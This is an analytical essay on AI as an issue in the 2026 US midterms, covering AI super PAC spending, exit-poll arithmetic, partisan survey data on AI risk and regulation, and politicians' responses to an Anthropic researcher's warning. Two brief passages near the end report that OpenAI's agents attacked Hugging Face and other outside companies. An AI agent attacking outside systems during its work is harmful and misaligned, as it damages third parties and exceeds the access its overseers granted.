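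Michigan's Abdul El-Sayed went further than most, calling AI the most important issue as election day approached, though he tied it to jobs and the cost of living, according to Curi (2026) in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. He also wants a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level AI agency, as in Sanders's bill. He won his Senate race. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff raised the risk of extinction in his victory speech, but mainly to attack the "tech titans" who warn of it while building themselves bunkers.

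Democrats were doing the same in their fundraising. In July, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that Andy Hall of Free Systems had found only 0.7 per cent of Democratic fundraising emails were substantively about AI. Those emails usually presented AI as an instrument of money, oligarchy and corruption. ynet attributed the safety campaign's success to this approach, which replaced an abstract fear of extinction with worries about jobs, children and nearby data centres. But a senator who wins by campaigning against high electricity bills does not have a mandate from those voters on superintelligence.

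### South Carolina, Ohio and Colorado

The size of the Democratic victory makes individual races hard to interpret. Democrats won 56 per cent of the national vote for the House and Republicans 42 per cent, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). Trump had won the national vote by about 1.5 points in 2024, so the swing towards the Democrats was roughly 15 points. A race is evidence about AI only if its result differs from what that swing would have produced.

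The result in South Carolina differed somewhat from the national swing. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Two committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the industry's largest bet on a competitive general-election race. Trump had carried the state by 18 points, so the national swing alone would have left Graham narrowly ahead, but she lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote.

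Data centres may account for those missing points, but Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and protecting children online, and Trump, who was very unpopular, had handpicked Graham. The result also doesn't show that the industry's money hurt Graham, because Miller and colleagues report that it arrived in the final weeks, when the seat already looked increasingly unsafe. Public First's Brad Carson concluded only that "being pro-data center can't help you".

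Ohio was the clearest contest over data centres. Democrats spent nearly $28 million there on adverts about them, and Republicans spent nothing. Sherrod Brown, who had lost his Senate seat in 2024, ran an advert called "Face of Data Centers" about his opponent, Senator Jon Husted. In July and August, 38 per cent of Brown's advertising money went on adverts that mentioned data centres. Brown won, and many Ohio towns voted the same day to restrict data centres. But Trump had carried Ohio by only 11 points, so an average swing would have elected Brown even if he had never mentioned data centres.

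Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado's 8th district is even weaker evidence of persuasion, because Republicans had won the seat by less than a point in 2024 and almost any Democrat would have taken it back. It matters more as a contrast with Alex Bores's defeat in New York. Rutinel had sponsored the country's first comprehensive state AI law and made it central to his campaign, with support from Public First. A legislator can therefore sponsor a strict AI law and still get to Congress, at least in a good year for their party.

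### How the networks did

The two largest networks mostly stayed out of the close races. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge's count of federal filings in late October, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Among Leading the Future's donors, Greg Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's staff, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That article also supplies the totals for the two networks below.

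| Network | What it wants | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled; most were in safe seats |
| Public First | Stricter rules for AI companies | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Tomorrow Together | To make AI a losing issue for Republicans | Not in this count | Won all six of its races |
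| Guardrails Alliance | To make the industry's support a liability | More than $1 million against one target alone | All of its targets lost |

Leading the Future has the better record of the two big networks, but only because it spent on safe races. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. They included Graham, Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Republican senator from Mississippi whose race took longer to call, also lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the network had supported in his primary, held a contested seat in Florida. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern for the cryptocurrency and AI committees combined, which won safe races but spent most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates.

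Public First's results also followed party lines. Its winners included Rutinel, Valerie Foushee and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI transparency law. Several of the Republicans it backed lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, although Celeste Maloy of Utah won. The two big networks disagree about regulation, but both did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans in close races. The simplest explanation is that candidates' party mattered much more than who funded them.

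The populists' record looks more impressive, but their targets might all have lost anyway. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted eleven candidates between them, and all eleven lost. Unlike the larger networks, these committees attacked candidates over AI itself. Most of their targets, however, were Republicans in close seats in a terrible year for Republicans. If each candidate had a 90 per cent chance of losing without the committees' involvement, and the races were independent, all eleven would lose about 31 per cent of the time. A national wave moves close races together, which makes eleven losses more likely.

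Other groups that spent heavily on Republicans, for causes unrelated to AI, did just as badly. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the party's main Senate fund spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its top races, while the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to beat Brown. A good test of the AI committees' spending would compare their candidates with similar candidates in similar districts where they spent nothing. The adverts are even harder to test this way. The Tech Oversight Project found its kind of message in every toss-up race for governor and 86 per cent of toss-up Senate races, which leaves hardly any close races without it for comparison.

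The most informative result may be a Los Angeles House race with no Republican candidate. Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a progressive, beat the Democratic incumbent Jimmy Gomez after Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him and $300,000 supporting her. The swing against Trump's party can't explain why one Democrat beat another, so this result is better evidence than the defeat of ten Republicans. It is still only one suggestive case, because Gomez might have lost because voters were tired of incumbents or wanted someone further left.

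### The exit poll

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These voters chose Democrats by about 65 per cent to 33. The poll's published figures don't directly give the vote of the other 44 per cent, but it follows from the national result. If S is the Democrats' share of the whole vote, their share among everyone else is

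(S − 0.56 × 0.65) / 0.44

With NPR's figure of 56 per cent for S, this comes to (0.56 − 0.364) / 0.44, or about 44.5 per cent. Rounding in the published numbers could move this by a couple of points either way. The same calculation gives Republicans about 53 per cent of this group. So voters who thought AI mattered were about 20 points more Democratic than voters who didn't, and if everyone had voted like those who didn't, Republicans would have won.

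The same gap could appear even if AI hadn't changed a single vote, so it doesn't show that AI won the election for the Democrats. When the figures are regrouped by vote, about 65 per cent of Democratic voters and 44 per cent of Republican voters called AI a crucial or major factor. People who were going to vote Democratic anyway may simply have worried more about AI, perhaps because they repeatedly saw their own party's adverts warning about it. People can also choose a candidate for one reason and agree afterwards that several others were important.

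The Iran war figures show why the gap should not be treated as an effect. Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026) cites exit polls in which 74 per cent of voters called the war a crucial or major factor, and 62 per cent of those voted Democratic. By the same formula, the Democrats' share among everyone else was 39 per cent. If each gap measured votes won, the war would have added 17 points to the Democrats' national share and AI more than 11, which together would account for half of all Democratic votes. Counting a few more issues, such as inflation, corruption or Trump himself, would bring the total to more votes than the Democrats received.

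Measuring the effect of AI on the vote would require knowing how the same people would have voted without it. The best available evidence suggests that few Republicans defected over data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. These are the voters a wedge issue would be expected to detach. A few defectors could have decided a close seat, but an exit poll can't identify them without a question about why people switched.

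According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than cited AI. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode sympathetic to AI safety, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash. ABC News found that 43 per cent of House voters wanted to express opposition to Trump, and that 96 per cent of them voted Democratic. Those voters made up roughly three-quarters of the Democratic vote. Petrol prices were at a record high for an election day.

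These categories overlap, so a ranking is less exact than it looks. Someone who blames a data centre for their electricity bill might tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote. Organisers from Make the Road Action, which knocked on hundreds of thousands of doors, say in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times) that voters kept raising utility bills, jobs lost to AI and the use of surveillance technology in immigration enforcement. An advert that ties data centres to bills may therefore work mainly because people already care about their bills.

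### Whose victory it was

Greg Casar, the co-sponsor of Sanders's superintelligence ban, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey told technology executives they would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas Democrats would print. Supporters outside Congress credited a broader economic populism. One of them, Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, argued that the alliance between Big Tech and the Republicans had created the conditions for it (Common Dreams, 2026).

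The populists can point to some notable winners. Will Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a Republican-held seat in Michigan while supporting a federal moratorium on new data centres, despite about $27 million of spending against him. But some of their other evidence has the same weakness as the committees' records. The organisers in *In These Times* note that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. In a year when Republicans lost nearly 50 House seats, this may only show that Palantir gave to many vulnerable Republicans.

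Republicans disagreed about what had gone wrong. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, thought AI was certainly a factor and that the slogan "beat China" had failed in places where the party needed it. A strategist who works with technology groups saw data centres as one example of a wider failure to explain how Republican policies would help ordinary people. Hot Air, a conservative site, listed Iran, inflation, immigration enforcement and corruption as the four main causes and did not include AI. The party needs a different AI policy if Joynes is right, but if Hot Air is right it could keep its current one and recover when petrol gets cheaper.

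Some people in the industry called the result a verdict on Trump, not AI. The exit polls best support this explanation, and CBS News (2026) likewise concluded that the election was "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that even the local votes on data centres don't amount to a general rejection, because the measures varied so much. Casar's claim of an early tremor is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require AI to have decided the 2026 election. He predicts that AI will matter more in 2028, which exit polls from 2026 can't refute.

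Politicians may act on the populist reading whether or not it is correct. Alex Jacquez of the progressive Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

The industry is still well placed to block AI regulation in Congress. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that such regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Markey won't need 60 votes for his subpoenas, though, because a committee majority can issue them and Trump can't veto them.

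## Whether AI risk divides voters: what surveys show

Senate Democrats will need four Republicans to pass most AI laws, and those Republicans will care what their voters think. Most Republican voters want the government to regulate AI more, but they worry about AI less than Democrats do and have more faith in the companies that build it. Few voters in either party call AI the country's biggest problem.

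News stories about polls often conflate how worried people are, whether they want more rules, whom they trust, and how much the subject matters to them. These attitudes need not go together. For example, in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), Julie Durham, a Republican from Toccoa, jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend but wants the government to help regulate it.

### Worry, rules, trust and salience

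The newest national figures by party come from four surveys. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) uses a February survey of 5,119 adults.

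| Subject | What people said | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% |
| Worry | AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% |
| Rules | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | The Pulse of NH | 80% | 54% |
| Rules | The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% |
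| Trust | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center | 74% | 61% |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 65% | 53% |

A year earlier, in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). But concern was moving in opposite directions in the two parties. Among Republicans it had fallen by nine points since 2023, while among Democrats it had risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025.

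The gap has probably reversed since then. YouGov's polling is better evidence of this than comparing different pollsters' questions, because YouGov asked about the same fear twice. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the liberal figure had risen to 61 per cent, while the conservative figure was almost unchanged at 44 per cent.

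Getting used to AI doesn't seem to have reassured people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in February 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly. Over about the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, from 51 to 52 per cent. In the ABC poll, half of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent thought it was good for society.

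Support for more regulation extends beyond people who are worried about AI. In the Annenberg survey, even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43 per cent thought the government had done too little. The question wasn't about a particular law, so people who answered "too little" may want quite different ones. The survey also found that 52 per cent wanted the federal government, not the states, to take the lead. Supporters of preemption could cite that figure, but people can want Washington to lead without wanting it to override state laws.

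Republicans used to be more likely than Democrats to distrust the government to regulate AI, but the reverse is now true. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to do so. With Trump in office, Republican distrust fell to 61 per cent and Democratic distrust rose to 74 per cent. These answers must partly reflect what people think of the president. In a separate Pew survey of March 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54 per cent) than trusted the United States (36 per cent).

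Eighty per cent of Democrats want more regulation and 74 per cent lack confidence in the government to provide it, so at least 54 per cent must hold both views, assuming that the two surveys' results apply to the same population. This is awkward for Sanders, whose superintelligence bill relies on a new federal department.

Trust in the companies has also become partisan, which is harder to attribute to the change of president. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats distrusted them. Axios found a similar change in its May 2026 Harris poll of company reputations, where OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Two years earlier the difference had been one point.

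Neither party has a clear lead on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51 per cent agreed with neither party's AI policies. Other polls have given each party a small lead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September put Republicans slightly ahead, while ABC's October poll put Democrats ahead by 26 per cent to 19. ABC had found the parties roughly level in April, so the Democrats' autumn adverts may have helped them a little, but about half of the public still trusted neither party.

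Few voters name AI as the country's most important issue. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 per cent chose it as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3 per cent put it second, while 46 per cent put the cost of living first or second. AI received 2 per cent on the same question in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reports that in May, 1 per cent of 1,500 likely voters in contested House districts thought AI should be Congress's top priority.

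These figures are lower than the 56 per cent in the November exit poll who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the polls asked different questions. Voters usually leave AI out when they can name only one or two issues, but they can call it major, along with several others, when they rate each issue separately. The three low figures also predate September's warnings about extinction and most of the data-centre adverts, so AI may have mattered more by election day.

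### Where extinction ranks among fears

Extinction was still the least common of the five fears that the ABC pollsters asked about in October, a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation put it in the news. They asked whether the growth of AI created a "high risk" of each:

| Risk | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
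| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of adults is still a lot of people for a danger of this kind. About as many Americans saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

Other polls seem to show much more fear, but people can be concerned about a possibility without considering it a high risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73 per cent very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a mid-September survey for Politico in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. (Politico's pollster was the London research firm Public First, not the American campaign network of the same name.)

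The parties were fairly close in the Politico poll. About 61 per cent of 2024 Trump voters and 72 per cent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 17 per cent of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. They differed far more on inequality, at 66 per cent to 36 per cent. A politician who wants to keep Republicans in the coalition would do better to talk about hacking, which worried majorities of both parties, than about billionaires getting richer.

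Loss of control ranks much higher when pollsters ask what the government should do. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. People may reason as Sanders does about small risks of enormous harm. But "human control" also covers lesser failures, such as an AI agent that hacks a company, so the figure doesn't measure how many people want protection from extinction in particular.

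When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

September's warnings don't seem to have changed people's overall opinion of AI much. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

### Age, sex and class

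Young adults use AI the most and have become much more worried about it. In 2021, 31 per cent of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any age group. By June 2026 the share had risen to 55 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose from 41 per cent in 2021 to 59 per cent in 2023, then fell to 47 per cent in 2026. People over 65 remain the most concerned on this question, at 59 per cent.

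However, young adults are the most likely to think AI is bad for society. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 thought so, compared with 53 per cent of people over 40. Worry about jobs is the most likely reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. In the Harris poll, 42 per cent of Generation Z expected AI to harm opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33 per cent of millennials, who already have careers. Young voters lean Democratic, so age may explain some of the gap between the parties.

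Men like AI more than women do. In Navigator Research's *Poll*, 57 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women had a favourable view of it. Men under 55 were the most favourable, at 63 per cent. This is consistent with young people's pessimism about AI, since many men aged 18 to 54 aren't young, and young women may be far more negative than young men.

Belief that AI will widen inequality varies much more by party than by income. In the ABC poll, rich and poor were about equally likely to expect more inequality, and majorities at every income level also saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The argument that billionaires will take the gains seems to persuade Democrats, including well-paid ones, more than it persuades low-paid Republicans.

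Workers' fear for their own jobs also differs by party. Among employed people in the Annenberg survey, 50 per cent of Democrats were worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32 per cent of Republicans. This may be because the two groups do different kinds of work, but Democrats may also have heard more warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that views of AI didn't closely follow age or party. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too.

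### Questions that leave out the cost

Surveys by organisations that campaign on AI find the most agreement between the parties. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in 2026. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans support a guaranteed off switch, while 84 and 83 per cent support not building AI until people can control it. The parties differ by at most five points, compared with more than 20 on the ABC and Annenberg questions about regulation.

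There is no reason to think the institute invented these answers, but supporting an off switch requires no sacrifice from respondents, and hardly anyone will argue for AI that people can't turn off. A result like this shows that voters share a goal, but it is a poor guide to how they would react to a bill after its opponents had spent $50 million telling them that it would destroy jobs and help China.

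Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, and 86 per cent still supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But this isn't much of a drawback for most Americans, because 64 per cent already think AI is developing too fast. Asking whether they would accept higher prices or a smaller pension would be a harder test of their support.

Poll results depend as much on the answers offered as on the question. Politico's poll asked whether to pause AI development or continue it, and 48 per cent chose a pause, including 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Very few people in the CBS survey wanted to stop AI completely. Sanders's bill would begin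 with an immediate pause, so the 30 per cent is probably a better estimate of its firm support than the 86 per cent.

In the CBS poll, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, a conflict that an opponent could exploit. Both could happen if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough. Otherwise people would have to choose, and Republicans would be more likely to choose racing China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Republicans in the AP-NORC poll gave more weight than Democrats did to economic growth and competition with countries like China.

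Survey results on data centres differ in a similar way. In the Annenberg survey, 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 per cent supported them and 30 per cent were neutral. In the ABC poll, 72 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community. Opposition may well have grown between the spring and October, but nearly everyone in the ABC poll took a side, so some of the difference probably comes from people who would have chosen a neutral option if offered one.

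For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. To make people weigh trade-offs, they showed each person pairs of imaginary regulations and asked them to pick one from each pair. The regulations varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied separately, this design, called a conjoint experiment, can measure how much each one affects people's choices.

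Safety had the largest effect. People chose regulations that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent against 44). This preference is clear but much less lopsided than in the campaigners' results, even allowing for pairs in which both regulations had the same aim. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety but didn't clearly prefer international rules, so they may not want a treaty.

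The study found a mixed pattern on class rather than a simple split between the people and the elite. Across the seven countries, support for regulating AI rose with age, education and income, but occupation made no significant difference. When people had to choose, those with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. They also more strongly preferred government control to company control.

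Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology didn't affect which regulations people preferred. This is hard to reconcile with the gaps between American parties, but the experiment combined seven countries and didn't mention any politicians. By contrast, a German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), found in a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. People can apply their political views more easily to a real law than to an imaginary one.

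### How party cues could divide voters

Polarisation, in which opinion on an issue comes to follow party lines, often starts with politicians. Most people begin with no firm opinion on a new and technical subject. Then well-known politicians in the two parties take opposite positions and repeat them until voters notice. Political scientists call these signals party cues. For example, a voter who hears Trump call the danger from AI a hoax has a reason to worry less if they like him, and more if they dislike him.

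People who follow politics closely usually hear the cues first and change their views first. Candidates adopt the same position because they need those people's votes in primaries, and everyone else then hears a clearer message from each party. Eventually, as with climate change, you may be able to predict what someone believes about the science from how they vote.

The Annenberg survey suggests that naming politicians widens the partisan gap on AI. Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little about AI. They were 65 points apart on whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, with 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans saying yes. That was still the smallest gap among the eight issues tested, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

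Republicans who identify with Trump's movement already differ from other Republicans on AI. In the ABC poll, 80 per cent of MAGA Republicans approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. These answers partly reflect affection for Trump, so the question about building more data centres is better evidence. On that question, 53 per cent of MAGA Republicans were in support, compared with 30 per cent of all adults. Trump has strongly supported data centres, and MAGA Republicans were the group most likely to agree with him.

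Republicans' views of Anthropic may also reflect its quarrel with the Trump administration, which the company angered early in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the Harris poll, Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats were only a point apart, while most other AI companies had become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats. But Anthropic is less familiar to the public. Pew found that 6 per cent of adults used its chatbot Claude and 44 per cent used ChatGPT, and people who barely know a company have little reason to rate it along party lines.

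Concern about AI's environmental effects has grown quickly on the left. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, up from about half in 2025. About four in ten Republicans felt the same. Democratic politicians were attacking data centres throughout that year, though companies were also visibly building more of them.

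Republican voters have not followed Trump on regulation. The share who thought the government was doing too little was 53 per cent in the Annenberg survey and 54 per cent in the ABC poll more than six months later. By then Trump had called the danger a hoax and invited the companies to police themselves. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which could hide a small change in opinion but not a large drop. In October 58 per cent of Republicans also opposed a data centre in their own community.

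An earlier study of local politicians suggests that events can narrow the gap between the parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. Republican support rose even though a Democrat was president and would have been in charge of the regulation.

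Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats supported almost every policy more strongly. Hatz and colleagues think this matters because, on polarised issues, people tend to follow their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. Agreement can also end quickly when a policy costs money. Only 24 per cent of the officials thought a universal basic income would be a good response to AI, and 58 per cent disagreed.

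Party cues aren't the only explanation for the recent gap among voters. A Democrat who thinks Trump is reckless has good reason to find powerful AI more frightening while he is in charge of it, even without a cue from Sanders. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of respondents where Trump or Sanders stands before asking for their own view. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans were wider in that half, cues would be influencing their answers.

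For now, a Republican senator who voted for an AI law would be agreeing with most Republican voters. The senator would be at risk in a primary if Trump opposed the law and mainly his followers turned out. Such a senator also has reason to hesitate because fewer Republicans than Democrats consider the risks of AI very serious. In September's Economist/YouGov poll, 29 per cent of Republicans called them very serious, compared with 53 per cent of Democrats (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

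## Conviction or calculation: how to judge politicians' motives

Most American voters want AI regulated, which gives politicians a reason to sound worried about it whether or not they are. In September 2026, dozens of them spoke up within days of each other. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". At least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, responded within a day by calling for regulation.

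### The replies to Coxon

Coxon gave up a financial stake to speak out. Axios reported that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. But Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that his message wasn't new. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a broader political reaction than earlier warnings received, including replies from lawmakers who seldom discuss AI.

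The Democrats who replied wanted different things. Illinois governor JB Pritzker called for a "louder" alarm and immediate action by the industry and Washington. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine", but thought regulation could let the research continue safely. Ro Khanna asked for a federal agency like those that oversee nuclear power and aviation, criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model, and protection for whistleblowers. By the weekend he also wanted to ban AI that improves itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

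As governor of California, Gavin Newsom could act as well as make demands. On 9 September he signed two laws on independent audits of AI companies, and on 18 September he ordered officials to speed them up and look into "kill switches" for shutting down AI systems. Jon Ossoff told a rally in Georgia that a capable president would rush inspectors into AI laboratories and lead the world towards a treaty (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*).

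A smaller number of Republicans joined in. Ted Cruz pointed to a bill on "catastrophic risks" that he was writing with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, asked Congress for mandatory incident reports and independent evaluations, though not a moratorium. Rascon notes in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* that this put Cox at odds with Trump, who wrote the same day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

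Ten representatives from both parties urged House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately, but Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes and began the election recess early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Many Democrats were already describing AI as an issue to take up in 2027. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior Democrat who would speak only anonymously said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The same lawmaker supported a new select committee on AI, partly so that committee staff would not have to learn the subject.

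Some writers on the left thought the Democrats had been fooled. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call the reaction a panic, prefer to use existing laws, and warn that a coordinated slowdown could turn the biggest AI companies into a cartel. Their criticism applies even to sincere politicians, who can still support bad laws.

### What the 2028 hopefuls said before and after

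By chance, some of these politicians' positions can be compared over time. In August, for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly. None embraced a halt, and about half didn't respond, including Newsom, Kamala Harris and Pete Buttigieg. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising Sanders, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

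Within four weeks, Harris called for slowing down advanced AI, Buttigieg said on television that "of course" it threatened humanity, and Newsom issued his order. Public attention had changed over the same period. Barack Obama had also told Democrats to put AI oversight at the centre of their agenda, and said the 2028 candidates would need a "clear plan".

However, some of the evidence had also changed. More of OpenAI's attacks on outside companies had come to light, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slowdown. A politician who relies on experts has good reason to worry more when people who profit from AI ask for it to slow down. The reversal is therefore consistent with either opportunism or learning.

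By early December the hopefuls had more to offer. NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026) lists several of their plans:

- Mark Kelly would tax leading AI companies to pay for retraining and higher unemployment benefits.
- Ruben Gallego would use a tax on the industry to fund public-service jobs, on the model of the New Deal.
- Wes Moore wants protections for workers and for people's likenesses, and insists that humans stay in control of increasingly autonomous systems.
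- Josh Shapiro wants federal standards, and says that responsible policy could mean slowing advanced AI until someone establishes that it is safe.
- Newsom has an advisory committee that recommends safety tests, incident reports and state power to limit the development of potentially catastrophic systems.

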